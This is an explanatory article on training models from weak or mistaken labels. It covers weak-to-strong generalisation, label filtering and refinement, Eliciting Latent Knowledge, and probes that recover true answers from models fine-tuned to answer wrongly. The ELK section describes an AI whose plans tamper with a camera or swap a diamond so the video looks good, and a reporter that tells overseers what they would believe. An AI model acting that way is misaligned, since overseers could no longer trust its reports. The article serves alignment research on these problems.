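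For ordinary photos, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which annotators recorded whether a photo was unusual in respects such as brightness, texture or shape. Linear classifiers could predict most of these yes/no judgements significantly better than chance from the activations of networks trained on ImageNet. The classifiers could also predict some judgements, such as whether a photo was unusually dark, from raw pixels or untrained networks. The researchers caution that these properties are probably not the true latent variables behind the photos.

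Johnston and Fusi provide a more direct test on images, because their questions depended on the variables they later tried to recover. They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained additional layers to answer yes/no questions about the position and rotation of chairs, or the position and size of simple shapes. They then trained classifiers, and probes that predicted the variables' exact values, on half of the range of variable values and tested them on the other half. Neither generalized well when using the pretrained network's own activations. After the additional layers were trained on the questions, the classifiers generalized well and the probes did moderately well.

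In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) also found that training on ten tasks separated the latent variables better than training on one. But their tasks had the network predict numbers, so the labels were already graded.

### When people supply the answers

The labels in these theorems are either correct or drawn from the classes in the model, but annotators may put a cut in the wrong place or ignore a variable. None of the experiments above trained networks on mistaken human answers to several questions, so what follows is an inference from the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues.

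Suppose the developers want a yes whenever x₁ is above 0, but annotators say yes only above 0.15. If x₁ is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotators mislabel 15% of the inputs. For an input with an estimated x₁ of 0.1 and effective noise of 0.1, the correct answer is yes, but the network learns to output Φ(−0.5), or 0.31, which means no.

The output still measures position. It places the input 0.05 below the annotators' cut, which is at 0.15, so x₁ is 0.1. A developer who believes the cut is at 0 would estimate x₁ as −0.05. Every other estimate would also be 0.15 too low, so the order of the inputs and the distances between them would still be right. A linear probe trained on a few correctly measured inputs would learn to add 0.15. A biased threshold can therefore make the network's answers wrong while leaving its representation intact.

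Experiments by Johnston and Fusi support part of this. They moved the cuts so that the questions became stricter or more lenient, as if different shoppers had different standards for ripe fruit. The networks then needed nine questions to reach both of the earlier levels of accuracy, almost the same number as before. But the network can't learn from the labels where the developers wanted the cut, so the D/2 limit still applies to its answers.

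Annotators can also tilt a cut by letting another variable influence their answers, for instance by calling a plant tall partly because its trunk is thick. This doesn't harm the representation as long as the tilted cuts still span the space. But if annotators base every answer on the same overall impression, the cuts become almost parallel, and small errors in the measured distances can cause much larger errors in the estimated position. If two cuts cross at only 10 degrees, the errors can grow about eightfold.

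Random labelling errors move the outputs towards 0.5. If annotators mislabel 30% of yes cases and 30% of no cases, outputs of 0.977 and 0.159 become 0.69 and 0.36. The noisy-label formula converts them back, so the position can still be recovered in principle, although a linear probe may read it less accurately.

Disagreement about thresholds could help. If annotators use different cutoffs for calling a plant tall, the network's output rises gradually with height, so it measures height even when the photo is perfectly clear.

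None of this helps with a variable that annotators never respond to. Suppose they also say whether each tree is alive, whether its bark is rough and whether its leaves are real, but judge all of these by appearance. A hundred such questions could determine the tree's appearance precisely and still not constrain how the network represents the difference between wood and plastic. One question that depended on the material, such as the result of an unreliable bark test, would constrain it.

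## Training a pretrained model on labels from a weaker judge

A pretrained language model may represent whether a solution to a maths problem is correct before it receives any labels. It may also represent other properties of the solution, such as its length or how politely it is written. The labels then only have to show which property the developers are asking about, and don't have to teach the model mathematics.

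A few labels, even unreliable ones, can be enough to pick out a property that a model already represents. Suppose a model represents 1,000 unrelated yes/no properties of solutions, including correctness, and receives 200 labels, of which 60 are wrong at random. Correctness matches about 140 of the labels. Each other property matches about 100 by chance, and the best match among those 999 typically reaches about 123. The labels therefore clearly identify correctness, although nobody could learn to check a proof from 200 labels with so many mistakes.

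This works only if the mistakes are random. If the person who gives the labels always approves long solutions, the model may also represent what this person would answer, which matches all 200 labels. Ordinary training then favours that representation over correctness.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model (the student) trains on a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than that supervisor.

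### Measuring how much the student gains

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual measure, performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the accuracy the student's pretrained model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

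PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the improvement. Accuracies of 60% for the weak judge, 61.5% for the model trained on its labels and 62% for the ceiling also give 0.75. Developers also need correct labels to measure the ceiling, so they can't calculate PGR for tasks that nobody can mark reliably, which are the tasks where they most need it.

### Small models in place of people

For the same reason, it is hard to test how well people can supervise a model that is more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues used small models as stand-ins for people. They trained a small pretrained model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. Their models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

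They tried this on three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, which they converted to yes/no questions. The small model's labels for these questions were probabilities, not just yes or no. The second was chess puzzles, where the models had to write the best move. In the third, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF.

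| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Preferred replies | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

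Student models did better than their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the results for predicting which reply people prefer are concerning because RLHF depends on that task. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

Prompting experiments also support the idea that labels select knowledge instead of supplying it. On seven of the language datasets, the researchers put five labelled examples in the prompt and did no training. With correct labels, this worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest student models on many tasks. With labels from a weak model, the largest students did worse than with correct labels, but they matched or beat students fine-tuned in the ordinary way on weak labels.

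Fine-tuning on weak labels also improved the students' internal representations. Linear probes trained on correct labels were 72% accurate on the original pretrained model and 78% accurate on the model fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap. The student's own answers were less accurate than the 78% probe. Developers with a few reliable labels might therefore fine-tune on weak labels first and then retrain the last layer on the reliable ones.

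### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues tried to improve the results by giving weight to the student's own answers. For each example, their "confidence loss" replaces the supervisor's label with the target

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives a solution a 0.3 chance of being correct, the student gives it 0.8, and α is 0.75. If 0.8 rounds to a yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student moves slightly further towards yes even though the supervisor's estimate was below 0.5. The weight α starts at zero and grows during the first fifth of training, so the student learns what the question is before its own answers have much effect on the target. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as yes, which relied on knowing that yes and no were about equally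 common.

On the language datasets, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly harmed small students. It can help only where the student's initial prediction is better than the label, because it reinforces the student's confident predictions whether or not they are correct.

No method worked on every task. In chess, the researchers trained a chain of models, each a little larger than the one that labelled its data, and the largest students improved substantially. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting which replies people prefer. On that last task, training the student first on the text of the replies, without any preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

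### Equal accuracy, different errors

In a yes/no task, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of examples, and the student agrees with 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785,

and it agrees with the supervisor on 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 84.5% of examples. A student that was always right would agree on only 70%. With ordinary training, Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had learned some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

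To find out which mistakes students copy, the researchers made several sets of labels for each dataset. Every set contained the same share of wrong labels, matched to the error rate of a real weak model. Only the choice of examples with wrong labels differed:

| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Those that the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest | Those on the longest examples |
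| Shortest | Those on the shortest examples |
| Uncertain | Those where the strong model, trained on correct labels, is least confident |
| Confident | Those where that same strong model is most confident and right |

The six students' results varied widely even though their labels were equally accurate, so accuracy was not all that mattered. Students largely ignored random errors and often kept improving throughout training. When trained on a weak model's labels, they often improved at first and then began to learn its errors, though the confidence loss reduced this. They learned errors much faster when the errors fell on the longest examples, presumably because length is an easy rule to learn.

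When students were trained to predict preferred replies on a much weaker supervisor's labels, their accuracy often started to fall well before they had seen every example once. Memorising random errors, as described earlier, takes many passes through the data, so these students must have learned patterns in the supervisor's mistakes instead. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment required correct labels, and stopping points chosen with the weak labels gave only about a third of the gain.

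Burns and colleagues separated the two kinds of error more cleanly in a simpler experiment. They trained linear classifiers on a model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. When trained on a supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained it on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to make them as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student recovered only to about that supervisor's accuracy. The student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, like the model that averages out misclicks but still labels plastic trees as real.

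### When neighbours correct a wrong label

A small model always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, so averaging can't remove its errors the way it removes random slips. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how a student can still correct some of these errors.

Their example is a supervisor made up of two rules, which label a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". All other texts stay unlabelled. The rules will mislabel a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time".

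A student that only counts words can fit every label by giving weight only to those two words. It then repeats all the rules' mistakes and can only guess about the unlabelled texts. Lang and colleagues report that a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation does better than the rules on the texts the rules cover, and reasonably well on the rest. The representation probably places the review of the wasted evening near other complaints, most of which have the right label.

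Suppose ten reviews are so similar that the student gives them all the same answer, and two have wrong labels. The student fits the labels best by answering all ten correctly, because matching the two wrong labels would mean mismatching the other eight. If eight of the labels were wrong, training would instead make the student answer all ten incorrectly.

Lang and colleagues turn this into a condition they call expansion. If any sufficiently large group makes up a share s of all mislabelled inputs, its neighbours, such as paraphrases, must include more than a share c × s of the correctly labelled inputs, where c is a fixed number. The student must also give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. Earlier theories required it to agree with every neighbour, which real networks don't do. Lang and colleagues prove that developers can check expansion on a finite sample, and their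 experiments, which they describe as limited in scope, suggest that it holds on real data.

Convincing plastic trees fail the condition if their closest neighbours are other plastic trees that are also labelled yes. Living oaks would not correct the error, because if the student treated them as neighbours, their yes labels would reinforce the wrong answer.

### The gain from failing to fit

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for a simpler kind of student, one that trains a linear layer on a fixed representation and minimises squared error. Divide the supervisor's average squared error into K, the part the student can represent, and L, the part it can't. Let A be the error that the student would make even with correct labels. For a student that fits the labels as closely as its representation allows,

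supervisor's error = K + L

student's error = K + A.

The student improves on the supervisor by L − A, so it does better whenever the supervisor's errors that it fails to learn are larger than its own limitations.

Suppose a supervisor scores photos for how tree-like they are, and the correct score depends only on the height of the plant. The supervisor's squared error is 0.05, of which 0.01 comes from misjudging height and 0.04 from being misled by the photo's brightness. A student that represents height but not brightness has K = 0.01, L = 0.04 and A = 0, so its error is 0.01. The mean squared difference between its outputs and the labels is 0.04, which equals its improvement over the supervisor. Li and Cai credit this link between misfit and gain to Charikar and colleagues (2024). If the student also represents brightness, it can fit the labels perfectly and does no better than the supervisor.

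The formula helps explain why larger students copied fewer mistakes. A large pretrained model may represent the right answer to a science question well but have no ready way to represent a small model's particular confusions. But a student that can't represent the truth has a large A and may do worse than its supervisor.

The most accurate supervisor therefore isn't always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai construct two cases where the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The formula would give these figures if A were 2 and the student absorbed 1 unit of the supervisors' error in the first case and 4 in the second. So a method like Dawid–Skene, which weights annotators by their estimated accuracy, can give most weight to the wrong annotators for a given student.

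Unlabelled data can't settle the choice either. Another of Li and Cai's constructions has two possible worlds that differ only in the correct answers. Each of two supervisors gives the same answers in both worlds, and so does a student trained on either supervisor. Training on the first supervisor raises the squared error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other. However many unlabelled photos the developers collect, they can't tell which world they are in, because comparing the supervisors shows where they differ but not which errors they share.

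A few correct labels can resolve this. Each supervisor produces one candidate student, and the developers need the labels only to compare the candidates, not to train a model from scratch. With three supervisors, the candidates have at most two independent differences, however large the student's representation is. These results hold for linear students. Fine-tuning a whole network changes its representation, so K and L are no longer fixed.

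### Too many labels and too large a student

Extra labels help average out random errors, but they can make the student worse when all the labels come from one supervisor with systematic errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study this in linear regression, where supervisor and student are the same kind of model and the student fits its labels exactly.

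Suppose predictions are weighted sums of two features. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but the supervisor has learned 1 and 0.5. The student is trained on a single example with feature values 10 and 1, which the supervisor scores as 10.5. Many pairs of weights give that score, and the training method finds the smallest pair, about 1.04 and 0.10. The first weight is still close to correct, and the error in the second has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.10. If the student is also trained on a second example in a different direction, only the supervisor's weights of 1 and 0.5 fit both scores, so the student learns the supervisor's full error.

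A single example can also make the student worse than the supervisor. With feature values 1 and 1, the student would have learned 0.75 for both weights, which is further from the truth than the supervisor's weights. On average, the student keeps more of what the supervisor learned about features that vary a lot and less about those that vary little. It improves on the supervisor if enough of the supervisor's error is in the features that vary little. If all features vary equally, the student loses signal and error in the same proportion, and Zeinalpour and Najafi find no improvement.

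They calculate how many labels the student needs when the features' variances fall off in a regular way. With at least as many labels as features, the student copies the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, the numbers of labels that let it improve on the supervisor depend on how quickly the variances fall and how noisy the supervisor's own training labels were. Sometimes almost any number is enough, sometimes the student needs more than a certain number, and sometimes it improves in two separate ranges.

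In a second model, the student is stronger than the supervisor because it has more internal features. Either the number of labels or the student's size can be the bottleneck. If labels are the bottleneck, the student can improve only while their number stays within a limited range. If size is the bottleneck, the student improves only above a certain size, and more labels then help. When there are plenty of labels and the student is large, it copies the supervisor.

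These are regression models, so their thresholds can't be used to decide how many labels to give a language model. But the general pattern may hold for language models too. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to language model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

### Learning which labels to trust

Developers can also leave out labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the supervisor's labels were right, but not when 70–80% were.

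Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge each label by the supervisor's last-layer activations instead of its stated confidence. Using questions with known answers, they train a small network, the trust function, to predict from these activations whether the supervisor's answer is correct. They then score the supervisor's answers to new questions and train the student on the highest-scoring ones. For the general-knowledge tests, they train the trust function on one collection of multiple-choice questions and apply it to others.

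The table shows the percentage of test questions that students answered correctly. Each row uses equal numbers of training examples, and the number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Task and models | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
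| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7 → 4 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1 → 13 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6 → 14 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Training on the most trusted labels usually worked almost as well as training on correct ones, and in the last row it worked better. This is partly because the trust function also changes which examples the student sees, and in chess it favoured easier puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student in the last row scored 43.6%, still above the 39.9% from randomly chosen puzzles with official solutions. Most of this student's advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles. Easiness alone doesn't explain the advantage, because randomly labelled puzzles of matching difficulty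 gave the same student only 35.9%.

PGR also counts accuracy that the student had before training. In the second row, where the supervisor was right 52.6% of the time, training on random weak labels gives a PGR of (86.0 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.97, but the untrained student would already score 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy of 79.4%, which gives (86.0 − 79.4) / (87.0 − 79.4), or 87%, for random labels.

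Filtering could also help with some systematic errors. Leaving out a plastic tree labelled as real avoids training the student on that mistake, though it doesn't teach the student to tell plastic trees from real ones. The trust function has to detect the mistake first, and it learned to do that from questions with known answers. It also worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

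The method would need a different input for human annotators, because developers can't read a person's activations. It might use the time an annotator takes to answer or the annotator's past record. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

### People in a hurry

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used real people as weak supervisors. They asked online workers to write answers to 1,000 instructions, such as explaining a concept, in one to two minutes each. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, a large pretrained language model, on these answers. The workers also compared pairs of answers, taking 30 seconds to a minute per pair. Each comparison is a choice between two options, but it differs from a yes/no label because it involves two answers rather than a single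 input.

Developers typically use such comparisons to adjust the fine-tuned model directly, here with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In tests with small models as supervisors, Ye and colleagues had found that DPO helped little when both the written answers and the comparisons were unreliable. The student learned the errors in the comparisons if they let DPO change it a lot, and couldn't unlearn the errors in the written answers if they restricted those changes.

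Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the training data:

1. Split the written answers into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the instructions in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask annotators to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace the old answer where they prefer the new one, up to a limit of 10–15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
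5. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised data, and repeat.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 written answers are good, and the models' new answers are good 70% of the time. The models then produce good replacements for 280 of the 400 bad answers and bad replacements for 180 of the 600 good ones. If annotators choose the better answer only 60% of the time, they accept 168 of the good replacements and 72 of the bad ones. The number of good answers rises from 600 to 696, ignoring the limit per round. Even poor judgement from annotators matters. In Ye and colleagues' tests, replacing answers without any comparisons made the student worse.

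With the hurried workers, refinement improved the student in both rounds. DPO either improved the student slowly or helped quickly and then levelled off, depending on how far the researchers let it change the model. In both rounds, workers were at least moderately confident in preferring the model's answer for more than 20% of the instructions. For example, one worker described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another worker preferred the model's correct explanation.

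So a model trained on people's flawed answers did write some better ones. But the study tests the effect of rushing people more than the effect of their being unable to do the task. The results most resembled the simulations with unreliable answers and reliable comparisons, which suggests workers could still compare answers quite well in under a minute. Another language model, GPT-4o, gave the final scores, and its preferences are an imperfect guide to which answer is better.

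### How far weak models resemble people

Burns and colleagues trained the small models on correct labels for the same task, so the models had learned the intended concept and their errors were mostly failures to apply it. Human annotators may instead apply a different concept very consistently, as when they count anything tree-like as a tree. Many of the "correct" labels also came from people. In the reply task they were people's preferences, so even a student at the ceiling had only learned to predict those preferences well.

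Human mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which helps them predict what people think, but they get little training in predicting smaller models' errors. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case, where copying was trivial, by adding to every prompt a statement of whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

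Real annotators probably fall somewhere between that case and the original experiments. They tend to make mistakes on recognisable kinds of input, as the CIFAR-10 workers did in the study by Wei and colleagues, so their errors are more like errors on the longest examples than random errors.

The students may also have found the right answers unusually easily, because their pretraining text probably contained questions similar to those in the language datasets, with correct answers written by people. To test whether students could still improve without that help, Burns and colleagues used DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. The labels came from AlexNet, an older image network with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Linear classifiers on two DINO models reached 60.7% and 64.2%, compared with ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, which gives PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. The DINO models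 had learned useful distinctions without seeing category names, and AlexNet's flawed labels were enough to train classifiers that used many of them.

That experiment removes the human answers from pretraining, but AlexNet's mistakes are still a machine's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which eight- and nine-year-olds label data for a strong model. The children's errors would come from what they don't yet understand, and adults could check the model's answers.

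## Learning what is true or learning what people would say

The weak-to-strong experiments could measure success because the researchers knew the right answers. Developers may also want answers to questions that people get wrong, where nobody can check the answer. A model might represent the right answer to such a question, but the labels it is trained on only record what people said about other questions.

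Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it represents in such cases. They wrote their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but doesn't reveal in its output.

### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, and people watch the room through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the recent video and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many plans for one whose predicted video looks good to people.

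Some plans produce a good video without protecting the diamond. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing an untouched room. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so its activations probably contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the video doesn't show it.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Annotators train it with labels for simple plans they fully understand. After training, the reporter might answer with what is true or with what people would say.

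A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's own picture of events. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the video and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when the video is the same but the facts differ:

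| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief hacked the camera and took the diamond | diamond | no | yes |

The human simulator reasons from the evidence a person would have, so it makes the mistakes a person would make, even if it has no aim of deceiving people.

### A thousand questions, then ten more

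Suppose annotators label 1,000 questions about the vault and get them all right, and both reporters give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 each time. Each reporter's cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, per question, and 10.05 in total, so the labels don't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. *ELK Proposal*, an essay that tries to solve the problem, points out that the human simulator fits the labels because it reproduces the process that generated them.

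The developers now add 10 questions about fake diamonds that look perfect on camera. Annotators check these stones with a gem tester and correctly label them "no". A simulator of someone who sees only the video gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, so its loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61, on each of the 10 questions. But a simulator of someone who also has a gem tester gets them all right.

| Reporter | Loss on the first 1,000 | Loss on the 10 fakes | Total |
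|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10.05 | 0.10 | 10.15 |
| Simulator of a person with a camera | 10.05 | 46.05 | 56.10 |
| Simulator of a person with a camera and a gem tester | 10.05 | 0.10 | 10.15 |

The 10 extra labels rule out the simpler simulator, but they don't distinguish the direct translator from the simulator of the better-equipped judge. Those two give different answers only when the gem tester is also wrong, and in those cases the D/2 limit applies again.

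Christiano and colleagues apply the same argument to several better kinds of label. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses, the operator might exploit one that an observer overlooks. A simulator of this observer would get the question wrong. A simulator of an observer who checks all 100 would get it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

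AI assistants could teach the annotators more physics, further improving the labels. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to learn something from data may take fewer resources than explaining it to people. The predictor could then still know more than the best-informed judge available.

*ELK Proposal* runs into a similar problem. It suggests making the AI do part of its thinking inside a simulation of a human mind, so that the AI has to express what it represents in human terms. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the AI could instead show the simulated person what imaginary extra cameras would see. This would help the person just as much during training, but a clever enough thief could fool the extra cameras too.

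Better labels still help, because they leave fewer cases in which the simulator is wrong. How much they help depends on how the system chooses plans. If one plan in 10,000 fools the better-equipped judge and the system compares a million plans, about 100 will fool her. A search for plans that look good may well pick one of these.

The calculation also assumed that annotators make no mistakes on the first 1,000 questions. If something fools them on 10 of these, the direct translator still answers correctly, so its loss is about 46 points higher than the other reporter's. Random mistakes wouldn't have this effect, since neither reporter could predict them.

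### Making the human simulator harder to learn

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the result depends on which one training finds more easily. Developers can influence this by adding a penalty to the loss. A penalty on complexity, for example, could favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret videos, while the translator only needs a way to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones.

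A penalty on description length favours the direct translator as long as the translation is simple. Suppose a model of human judgement takes 1,000 units to describe. Translating from a small predictor might take 200 units, but translating from a huge one that tracks individual atoms might take 5,000. The human simulator would still take 1,000 because the people it models haven't changed, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator.

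Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time. The predictor has already computed what happened, and the direct translator can reuse the result, whereas the human simulator has to interpret the video from scratch. But if the training questions are easy to interpret, the simulator needs little extra time. The developers would need training questions that require a lot of computation from a simulator and little from a translator, and nobody had a reliable way to write them.

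In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. One winning proposal used the fact that a human simulator can change its answer abruptly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen with a picture of the diamond, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator reports the theft all ten times. A human simulator reports the first nine thefts but says the diamond is safe on the tenth, although that attempt hardly differs from the ninth.

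The proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's activations barely change. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its conclusions as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, so a direct translator's answers would also change sharply.

ARC rejects a method if it can describe any plausible case where the method fails. These arguments therefore show that no known penalty guarantees a direct translator, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce one. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case.

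### Would a network represent the truth at all?

Leo Gao's essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the source of the earlier tree example, gives a reason to expect something like the human simulator. A language model learns to predict text. When a character in a text meets a convincing plastic tree, what the character says next depends on how people recognise trees, including the mistakes they make, and may not depend on whether the tree is real.

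Gao also argues that a model's grasp of language doesn't solve the problem. A developer can ask whether something is "actually" a tree, but the model also has to interpret "actually", and may do so by predicting what people would accept.

A reader of the essay objected that a model that acts in the world and gets feedback from a person would have to learn what "tree" refers to. Gao replied that the feedback comes from the same fallible procedure, so someone who approves of a tree would also approve of a good papier-mâché copy.

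The argument is a good reason to expect language models to represent human judgement. It is a weaker reason to expect them to represent nothing else, because they also have to predict what happens after the judgement. For example, the tree may later melt in a fire, and a model that represented only the character's opinion would be worse at predicting this than one that also represented the tree as plastic.

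Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different systems end up with many of the same concepts because those concepts are useful for predicting the world. Whether a tree is wood or plastic affects its weight, how it burns and whether it grows, so any system that predicts these things can use the distinction. If the hypothesis is true of the concepts people care about, a reporter could find "tree" or "diamond" in the predictor with little translation, and training might favour the direct translator because it would be the simpler of the two.

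Gao says much of his remaining optimism rests on this possibility, but he expects more capable models to have concepts less like ours. If a model predicts a camera image by simulating every molecule in the room, even a person who understands exactly what the developers are asking would have to work out which molecules make up the tree. So the disagreement is partly about whether models' concepts become more or less like human ones as the models become more capable.

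Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong study, has argued that it should take few bits to specify the truth. The bits could be the correct answers to yes/no questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers, is true. There is no particular reason to expect a system that only reports human opinion to match these answers. If a model contains a million other candidate properties, and each matches any given answer with a probability of one half, the expected number that match all of 30 answers is 1,000,000 / 2³⁰, or about 0.001. Thirty bits would thus be enough to single out the truth, even though we don't know what the bits are.

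Gao accepts that the description may be short, but says that this doesn't make the direct translator easy for a network to learn. Something with a short description can still take an enormous amount of computation. "The prime factors of this number" is a short phrase even if the number has a thousand digits and no computer could find the factors. The network also has to implement the translation in its weights, and training may never produce it if no training example requires it.

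The count of 30 bits also assumes that truth is among the properties the model already represents, as did the calculation with 200 noisy labels in the previous section. Researchers can test this assumption on questions whose answers they know.

### Models that are wrong when Bob asks

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers and then looked for the right ones in their activations. They made 12 sets of yes/no questions and fine-tuned eight pretrained language models on each set, producing 96 models. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a mistaken rule if it contained "Bob".

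| Question | Rule for the label when the prompt mentions Bob |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit of the result is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78 |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does the first sentence contradict the second? | Yes if the second contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

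Bob's mistakes are systematic, like the errors annotators share. Someone who believes the largest city is always the capital would make the same mistakes as Bob.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts only. For those prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to output, so the labels don't determine whether a probe learns to predict the correct answer or the model's output. Testing the same probe on Bob's prompts shows which one it learned.

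Probes on the middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer when the model output Bob's. Probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes matched the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on Alice's prompts as a probe on the best layer.

They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between probes trained on Bob's answers and probes trained on correct answers.

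In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type reached an AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's own labels reached 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts reached 0.87. The recovered share of the gap was therefore

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.76,

or 75% before rounding. The share ranged from 92% for judging whether a review is positive to 40% for a set of science questions, leaving out the questions about capitals and authors, where the gap was too small to give a meaningful figure. It was higher for more capable models.

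The researchers also trained probes to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts. On Alice's prompts, these probes didn't switch to the correct answers that the models were giving. The models may therefore have represented both the truth and the result of Bob's rule, whichever they were about to output.

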